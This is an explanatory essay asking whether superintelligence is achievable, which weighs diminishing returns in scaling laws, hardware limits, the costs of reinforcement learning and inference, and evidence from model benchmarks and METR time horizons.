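# Is superintelligence achievable? Diminishing returns to scaling and the limits of hardware

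## Stating the claim precisely

Superintelligence is intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. No such system exists today, but some companies say they aim to build one. Safe Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, works only on this, and Meta set up a division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025.

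Some researchers think these projects will fail, or will fail as long as they rely on present methods. They argue that returns diminish, so each improvement takes more computing, data and money than the one before. They also argue that the chips that supply the computing are getting close to physical limits, so the supply can't keep rising to meet the growing need. If both claims are true, machine ability should level off somewhere. The dispute is about where and when, and people who use the argument often mean quite different things by it.

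Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly between authors. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect that far outclasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but cannot, for example, hold a conversation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar by requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that outperformed every living scientist, but not a thousand of them working together, would meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's.

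Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower target than superintelligence. It means a system that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores machines on tests adapted from human psychology. Other definitions, collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), refer to most economically valuable work or to most human professions. Some professions, such as plumbing, involve physical work, so it matters whether physical work counts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refers only to cognitive tasks, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes him for leaving out abilities like locomotion. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition altogether, because people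 differ too much to give a fixed reference point. That objection is fair for AGI but matters less for superintelligence, because a system far above the best people in nearly every field would exceed human level however that level is defined.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom's book separates three forms of superintelligence, and a shortage of hardware bears on each differently.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a million times human speed, a year of thinking would take about half a minute. People usually take this idea seriously because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. That ratio overstates the computer's advantage, because the brain does far more in parallel and a computer needs a great many cycles for anything resembling a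 thought. A limit on chip speed affects this form of superintelligence most directly.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. The number of chips and the electricity bill matter more to it than the quality of any one chip, and factories can keep producing a chip after it has stopped improving. But a collective is weak at tasks that can't be divided. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, notes that one person working at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner.

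A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, as people are smarter than other animals. Hardware constrains it only indirectly, by limiting the size of system that anyone can afford to train and run. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed capping a machine's hardware as a safety measure, but conceded that a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality. Nobody knows how much computing power a given improvement in quality would take, so this form of superintelligence is the hardest both to rule out because of hardware limits and to predict with confidence.

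### Training, compute and Moore's law

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation containing billions or more of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real one, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have shrunk the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The measure of error is the loss, and lower is better. In symbols, training searches for the model *f* that minimises

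(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is a piece of text, *y*ᵢ is what actually came next, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess and *n* is the number of examples. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. At no point does anyone write down rules for being intelligent. The hope is that skill acquired on the examples carries over to cases outside them.

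"Compute" is the amount of arithmetic used to train and run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A chip that manages 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, so ten thousand of them training a model for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ if they were never idle. Real chips are idle some of the time, so the actual total would be lower. That total is the model's training compute. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers, including any long reasoning before the answer, so the developer pays for it with every use but pays for training only once.

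Moore's law is the best-known reason for expecting compute to get cheaper. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild, drew a line through five data points and extended it ten years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that the line showed the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubling every year, to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, credited the popular figure of eighteen months to an Intel colleague who was talking about processor performance.

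The "law" was an observation that became an industry's timetable, and people apply it to different quantities. Bostrom suggested restating it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is what matters for forecasting AI. According to TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Gelsinger, as Intel's chief executive, denied that the law was dead and put the recent doubling time at about three years. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, declared it dead because the cost per unit area of silicon now rises faster than the number of components that fit on it. Both can be right, because Gelsinger was talking about density and Hutcheson about cost.

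### Impossible, out of reach, or just not soon

"AI will never get there" can mean that superintelligence is impossible, that present methods won't produce it, or that it won't come soon. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Showing that superintelligence is impossible would take something like a proof that performance stops near the human level. Some tasks do have such a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so no intellect can beat a careful ten-year-old. If science, engineering and persuasion had the same kind of ceiling, superintelligence would be impossible. In Go, however, programs went from strong amateur to superhuman play within months, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy note, so the best human players were well below the limit.

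Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI, not just superintelligence, is impossible. They say that a computer can only execute mathematical models, and that a person in a natural and social setting is a complex system whose behaviour never settles into stable statistics. Low error on past data implies low error on future data only if both sets of data come from the same distribution, and they argue that in human affairs they don't. To show how averages can mislead, they borrow a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Average wealth across many players grows 5% a round, but a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

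Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that their argument does not concern computing speed or hardware. A slowdown in chip progress therefore does not support their thesis, and a skeptic who cites both is making two separate arguments. The last step of the thesis seems to claim too much. Past performance does not guarantee success in a changing world, but people also learn from a limited past, and they cope without a guarantee. Another argument for impossibility, which *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, is that intelligence is inherently biological. If that is a claim about what should be called "intelligence", a machine might still be able to outperform every scientist alive.

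The claim about present methods is more modest. If developers raised training compute a hundredfold several times, and the models still failed just as often to learn an unfamiliar skill that people pick up in an afternoon, that would be good evidence that the method was at fault rather than a lack of compute. But claims of this kind have a mixed record. Bostrom himself wrote in 1998 that backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Engineers now use it to train models with many billions of parameters.

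High cost is enough to support the claim "not soon". If the necessary training run would cost a thousand times what anyone is likely to spend this decade, superintelligence won't arrive soon, even if physics allows it and the method is sound. Slower chip improvement is evidence of high cost, but it doesn't show that present methods would fail at every scale, let alone that no method could succeed. Even if present methods would fail at every scale, superintelligence might still come soon, because someone might find a replacement method next year.

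### The required amount, the available amount and the rate

Much of the argument about timing, on both sides, has the same form. Someone estimates the computing required, *R*, and the computing available now, *A*, and then assumes that the available amount multiplies by some factor *g* each year. The gap closes after

*t* = log(*R*/*A*) / log(*g*) years.

Bostrom's 1998 paper is a clear early example. He estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹², and he assumed that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months. Reaching the low estimate from there takes about six doublings, and he expected it between 2004 and 2008. The high estimate takes about sixteen, and he expected it between 2015 and 2024.

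His two requirements differ by a factor of a thousand, but this shifts the answer by only ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. The answer depends on the logarithm of *R*, so even large errors in *R* change it relatively little. It is much more sensitive to the doubling rate. If doubling took three years, as Gelsinger suggested for transistors, the same ten doublings would take thirty years, which is why the skeptical case relies so heavily on progress in chips slowing down.

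But chips are only part of the rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result about threefold a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, warning that every factor is uncertain. If the gap were a factor of a million, tenfold annual growth would close it in six years. If chips stopped improving and the other two trends somehow continued, it would take about seven years. With chip improvement alone, it would take 34. A forecast based only on Moore's law therefore leaves out most of the recent growth, although spending is the factor that most obviously can't keep growing at this pace for decades.

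The weakest term is *R*. Grace (2015) took a 1990s estimate of the brain's computing power by the roboticist Hans Moravec, applied then-current prices, and found that renting that much hardware would cost about $3 an hour. She observed that if the estimate was right and hardware was what mattered most, the robot revolution should already have arrived. Since it hadn't, either the estimate was too low or hardware of the right size wasn't enough without software to match. An estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind also omits the computation needed to train one, which is separate and may be much larger. And all these figures are for human-level ability. No one has measured the requirement for superintelligence, so neither skeptics nor optimists can show whether it exceeds the supply.

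Some arguments for superintelligence do not take this form. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, explicitly declined to assume that Moore's law will continue or that hardware trends determine progress in software.

### Why "no exponential lasts for ever" settles so little

Moore himself said in his 2003 talk that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially for ever. This is not in serious dispute. Even Bostrom, whose forecast depended on Moore's law, wrote that the law must eventually fail, because there are physical limits on how densely matter can store and process information and civilisation can't expand faster than light. He doubted that the law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

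What the principle lacks is a number. Growth that runs into a ceiling often follows an S-curve, and the simplest version is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the growing quantity, *r* its early growth rate and *K* the ceiling. When *N* is 1% of *K*, growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential, a difference that would vanish in the noise of any real data on AI. One curve with its ceiling at a hundred times today's level and another with its ceiling at a billion times look almost identical from here. Past growth can't tell them apart, which is as awkward for people who extrapolate the trend as for people who announce its end.

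Moore's record shows how hard it is to guess *K*. He once thought chip makers would never make features much smaller than one micron, a couple of wavelengths of visible light. Later he thought a quarter of a micron might be the limit. By the time of the talk, factories were mass-producing chips with 0.09-micron features.

The same talk includes a good example of the argument. Moore had extrapolated the growth of the chip industry's revenue and of world economic output, and the lines crossed in 2017, when chips would have been the entire economy. That couldn't happen, so revenue growth had to slow before then. The argument works because Moore identified the limiting quantity and its size. Anyone who argues that superintelligence is unachievable must also identify what runs out (electricity, data, money, heat removal) and show that it runs out below the level that superintelligence requires.

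### What the human brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level ability is physically possible at that power, and no argument from diminishing returns or chip physics can refute this. Running a brain from birth to age 20 takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity for a European household. That figure excludes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's design.

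The brain doesn't prove that intelligence far above the human level is possible, but there are reasons to expect that it is. Skulls limit the size of brains, neurons are slow, and *Superintelligence 5* lists other advantages of digital minds, such as copying and direct editing. These are decent reasons to think evolution stopped short of the best possible design, but they aren't proof, as a working example would be.

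The brain also doesn't prove that chips can match it. Neurons and transistors work differently, and silicon might need far more power or space for the same result. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is material but deny that this makes it programmable, because they think no one could obtain the equations and the starting state for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are right that knowing the brain is physical doesn't give us a program for it. Yet evolution produced brains without a mathematical model, and training finds parameters that work without anyone first writing a theory of the task. Simulating a brain particle by particle is one way to get a mind out of a computer, and surely the way that needs the most computation.

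If chips could match the brain, their power consumption would limit how many artificial minds could run. A one-gigawatt data centre could support 50 million minds if the chips were as efficient as the brain, or 50,000 if they needed a thousand times as much power. Even 50,000 might amount to a collective superintelligence, depending on how well the work could be divided among them.

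## Reading what scaling laws say about returns

The claim that returns diminish rests mostly on scaling laws. Researchers get these by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula to the results. The simplest formula is

loss = *a* · *C*⁻ᵖ

where *C* is the training compute. The constant *a* is the loss at one unit of compute, and it depends on the text and on how the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponent *p* sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the loss by *k*⁻ᵖ, wherever one starts, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/*p*) times as much compute.

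A language model's loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 6 means the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

### The million-fold halving

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found exponents of about 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for compute. The compute exponent assumes that the developer splits the budget optimally between a bigger model and more training.

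With *p* = 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues said that a power law means diminishing returns. They were impressed by how regular the trend was, because that regularity lets a developer estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it.

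The formula can't hold forever. It predicts that the loss will approach zero as compute grows, but no model can predict text perfectly, because earlier words don't fully determine what comes next. Kaplan and colleagues, who also noted this, found that two of their equations contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that the loss might level off there at about 1.7. The contradiction arose because they thought the best amount of data grew much more slowly than model size, a view that later researchers rejected.

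### Adding a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. They estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

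Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan's group earlier concluded that most extra compute should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann's group found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, on nearly every test with the same compute.

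Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected some of the numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula, getting a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Its error bars were also so narrow that they would have required 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used the same graph and also found the error bars too narrow, by a factor of more than forty, but the advice to scale model and data equally still holds.

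*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains most of the disagreement between the two groups. Kaplan's group did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model, and most of their models were small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) confirms this explanation by experiment. It reproduces Kaplan's result, then moves it towards Hoffmann's by counting the computation in the network's last layer and shortening a warm-up phase at the start of training.

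Accounting for the floor greatly changes the result. Pearce and Song give a compute exponent between 0.155 and 0.178 for the part of the loss above the floor, so halving that part takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute, far less than a million times.

| Increase in compute | Total loss remaining, Kaplan and colleagues (exponent 0.050) | Loss above the floor remaining, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (exponent 0.178) |
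|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 66% |
| 100 times | 79% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 9% |

For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is a floor that scaling can't reduce. More compute could therefore remove only about 0.16, far less than half the loss. Hoffmann's original formula leaves 0.23, almost half as much again, though both formulas were fitted to much the same experiments.

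Neither fit is very reliable far outside its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to runs that used less compute and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model and warns against taking it for a universal theorem. That warning applies equally to optimists and pessimists who extend the line by a factor of a million.

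### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Under any of these formulas, returns diminish by construction, because each additional unit of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. This was already true in 2020, when the recent run of progress had barely started. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the essayist Gwern wants to reserve the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict.

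Suppose a developer spends ten times the compute and Kaplan's law predicts an 11% fall in loss. If the loss does fall by 11%, returns have diminished as expected, and we learn nothing new about the limits of AI. A fall of only 4% would mean that scaling is yielding less than the law predicts. People who announce that scaling has "hit diminishing returns" often have evidence only of the expected slowdown, but draw a conclusion that would require a shortfall like the second. To support it, they need to compare the improvement with what the law predicted.

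Even a real shortfall needn't be permanent. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) treats a "wall" as specific to a task, a resource and a range of budgets, and notes that different causes look alike over a short stretch of data. Further experiments can separate them. If longer training restores the old slope, the cause was a temporary bottleneck. If a differently built model does better on the same data, the cause was the old design. If several good designs converge on the same loss, that loss is more likely to be a real floor, though researchers would need to test a wide range of budgets to be confident.

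### Why loss is a poor measure of ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't matter much. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%. The model now usually answers correctly, but its average loss falls by only ln(9)/1000, or about 0.002, which is a tenth of a percent of a typical loss. A model could reduce its loss by the same amount by predicting commas slightly better, which users wouldn't notice.

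The effect is even larger on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of the time. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9% raises its completion rate to 90%.

The refitted formula puts the losses of two real models, Chinchilla and Gopher, at about 1.97 and 2.00, a difference of just over 1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the same in two. The two models also differed in some training details, so the formula may not account for the whole gap in scores.

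Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers still see jumps on some tasks as models grow. We therefore can't infer from the rate at which loss falls whether ability is levelling off or when the next useful ability will arrive.

The floor also doesn't mark human-level performance. A model at the floor would predict the results of a chemistry experiment from a description of the method as well as the text allows. Chemists can't do that reliably, which is why they run experiments. No scaling law includes a loss at which a model becomes superintelligent, so we can't use these curves to work out how much compute superintelligence would take.

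### Arguments that the price is prohibitive

Pessimists can accept all this and still argue that the cost of further improvement rises too fast for anyone to pay. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) made an early version of this case. Drawing on 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and similar tasks, it compared the error rates of published systems with the computation they used. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, computation grew as about the ninth power of the inverse of the error rate, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computation.

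They also gave a theoretical reason to expect the computation needed to rise steeply as error falls. Statistical error shrinks at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. Networks of the kind they studied need parameters in proportion to the data, and training computation grows as parameters times data, so four times the data takes sixteen times the computation. At best, then, computation grows as the fourth power of the improvement in error. They measured roughly the ninth power, and took the gap as a sign that large improvements in method were possible. For object detection and a couple of other tasks, their estimates were near the fiftieth power, but these relied on cruder data about how many chips each team had used and for how long.

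Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable. The compute needed for further progress did rise steeply, but "rapidly" now looks wrong, because developers kept raising compute by large factors and the systems kept improving. The estimates are also a less precise guide than experiments in which one team changes the scale and holds the rest fixed, because they compare different teams' systems and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet results.

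The physicists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued in 2025 that language models were running into a wall. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) restate and defend the argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They define a wall strictly, as a regime where more data makes the model worse, and grant that nobody has found one. They object that the scaling exponents are tiny, typically 0.05 to 0.10. With an exponent of 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. The usual grid methods for solving physics equations need only about 1.4 times the resources to halve their error, and Monte Carlo simulation, which physicists consider slow, needs four times.

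Critics replied that the small exponents come from ignoring the floor. Succi and colleagues answer that the floor makes the returns worse. Once the reducible part of the loss is small, even a large cut in it barely lowers the total, so the effective exponent of the total loss falls towards zero. They calculate that a floor of just 1% of the starting loss dominates once the resource has grown about a million-fold.

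The calculation is right, but it uses the total loss instead of the loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues had already described what happens if someone appends a string of random tokens to every text. The loss rises by a constant that no model can remove, and the exponent of the total loss shrinks, yet the model is no worse at anything. Halving the loss above the floor takes 50 to 90 times the compute. The objection from Succi and colleagues is therefore weaker but still fair, since 50 times is far more than four.

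Their explanation of *why* the exponents are small is more interesting. It uses a simple model by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose that describing the data takes *d* independent coordinates, and that a network works like a map that divides this *d*-dimensional space into *N* cells and draws a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a cell is then *N*^(−1/*d*). The squared error of a straight-line approximation grows as the fourth power of the width, so

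loss ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*).

Succi and colleagues put *d* at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, close to what Kaplan's group measured for compute. Any data with more than 40 dimensions would have an exponent below 0.1, and rough, jumpy data would have an even lower one. If this picture is correct, the slow returns come from the data, and ordinary engineering won't remove them. But *d* isn't entirely fixed. Succi and colleagues also remark that language models already compress spaces of several thousand dimensions to about 100, and a method that compressed further would have a higher exponent.

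The philosopher Toby Ord gives the most careful version of the argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so Kaplan's result means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally call a problem intractable if the compute it required grew that fast. He adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for each result but have not changed the exponent.

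Ord's figures are sound, but his conclusion depends on how he defines accuracy. When the loss in Kaplan's graph falls from 6 to 3, accuracy by Ord's definition doubles, while the typical probability of the right token rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, a twentyfold improvement for the same millionfold increase in compute. Neither number is the true measure of ability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that two more halvings of the loss would probably be "game over". He is almost certainly right that they won't happen, but the reason is that even one more would take the loss to 1.5, below every estimate of the floor given above.

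He also observes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, that GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and that each step brought a noticeable leap. Under the refitted formula, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by a little more than half. One noticeable leap per halving is a more useful summary of this history than any exponent, although it rests on two cases.

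Ord doesn't conclude that scaling must fail. He thinks progress has been impressive over time but poor per unit of resources, and that a model's economic value may rise much faster than its technical scores. If revenue from each model covers the cost of a larger one, scaling can continue until power, chips or data run out. He also suggests that this inefficiency is a hint that better methods exist, since people learn from far less text.

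### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Everything above concerns the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can now also use compute for reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards correct answers, and for inference, where more compute lets the finished model reason for longer.

Ord (2025) argues in *How well does RL scale?* that RL scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. His estimate is based on a graph of scores on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, which OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, one of its first reasoning models. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At half the slope, RL would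 need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Without rounding the slope to half, the figure is about 4,000, so the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Unlike training, inference costs money every time a model answers. If most new ability comes from thinking longer, the cost of that ability grows with use. Ord concludes that progress from scaling will be slower than many people expected.

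Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of Ord's argument. When a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems cheaper than more RL, and RL's gains come largely with longer outputs. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the graph's compute axis, and Ord had to read slopes off a handful of points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. Epoch AI adds that RL was a small share of training costs in the days of o1, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. The 10,000-fold figure therefore describes one company's early attempt and shouldn't serve as a law, though none of this shows that RL scales well.

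Epoch AI also replies that the burden doesn't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls, very roughly, five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones and chips and software improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

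Epoch AI cautions that there may be a size below which no model can handle long, varied work, however well it has learned from a larger one. It also says that small models trained this way seem more brittle and that benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real work.

### What a task costs

Evidence on cost per task seems to conflict, mainly because people measure different things. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected past and current prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of achieving a given score has dropped rapidly in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also note that much of the improvement in the best scores has come from using more expensive models. The best available result can therefore get more expensive every year even though all earlier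 results become cheaper to match.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that frontier models have not become more expensive relative to the human labour they replace as they have improved. It compared costs at each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Inference costs per task had risen sharply, but because the tasks were longer. For a task at its own time horizon, a frontier model costs about 3% of what a human would. This matters to skeptics because if that share were growing, the newest abilities would increasingly depend on heavy spending, and graphs of what AI can do would overstate what anyone can afford to do with it.

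Half of the attempts at that horizon fail. If each attempt costs 3% and a user can cheaply tell success from failure, a success takes two attempts on average and costs 6%. If an expert needs an hour to check the work, the saving may be much smaller. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress has come mostly from overspending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains the confusion well. Spending ten times more on the *same* task soon becomes unaffordable, but human labour also costs ten times more when the task is ten times larger.

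The comparison with human wages stops being useful for superintelligence, because work that no human can do has no human price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could make no progress on. Needing that much inference would make such a system too expensive for everyday use, but a proof or a drug design has to be found only once. The reply leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

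## Checking whether progress has slowed

Loss is a poor guide to ability, so the way to check whether progress has slowed is to look at what successive models can do. People have announced a plateau several times since 2022. Most of those announcements look mistaken in light of what came next, though some of the reasons behind them have held up better.

### Announced plateaus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supplied the best-known phrase in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, where he wrote that AI "may already be running into scaling limits". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 wrote more fluently but had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and a colleague, Ernest Davis, had given GPT-3 a story in which someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking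 the mixture and dying. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the article, and a commenter on Marcus's newsletter pointed out that it was a significant advance on GPT-3.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. GPT-4 isn't AGI, so it doesn't refute that claim. But he also suggested in the essay that the limits might already be close, and anyone who took this as a forecast for the next few years was badly wrong.

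In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the largest new models at OpenAI and its competitors were improving less than their developers had hoped. The reports were probably accurate, since GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released three months later, struck many users as a modest improvement. By then, however, developers were putting compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the gains from those more than compensated for the shortfall. Many readers wrongly concluded that AI progress as a whole had slowed, because the reports covered only one way of using compute.

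GPT-5 got a similar reception in August 2025. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* was already in draft at the launch, and its author left the existing points alone because the model was so "uneventful". METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares this with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, Grok 4. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes. One reader doubted that any model that year would handle tasks eight times as long as GPT-5 could. That was a reasonable guess for 2025, but in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached three to four hours at 80%, roughly eight times as long as GPT-5, though METR had changed some of the tasks in between.

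Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a more careful verdict at the time. He had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by then, but he saw no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs. Yet horizons were growing faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record.

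Late in 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, whose main argument concerns hardware, suggested that Google's Gemini was a sign of a plateau. Google's next release cast some doubt on this. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. Three months later, it reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Earlier scores on the same puzzles had looked flat. An April 2025 post on an online forum listed scores of zero for OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, with only a couple of newer reasoning models above zero and none above 5%. But the test was a few weeks old, and its designers had chosen puzzles that existing models couldn't solve. A score of zero also doesn't show how close a model is to solving them. Other forum users replied, correctly as it turned out, that nearly all the models on the list predated long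 reasoning and that scores on tests like this often jump within a generation or two.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method behind the most famous graph in this debate. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of software and reasoning tasks while METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. They almost always succeed at the shortest and fail more often as the human time grows, so METR can fit a curve of the form

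probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how sharply success falls off. When *t* = *h*, the probability is 50%.

METR estimated the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview soon afterwards. The last figure is a lower bound because the suite had too few hard tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, its score depends on a handful of long ones, and METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

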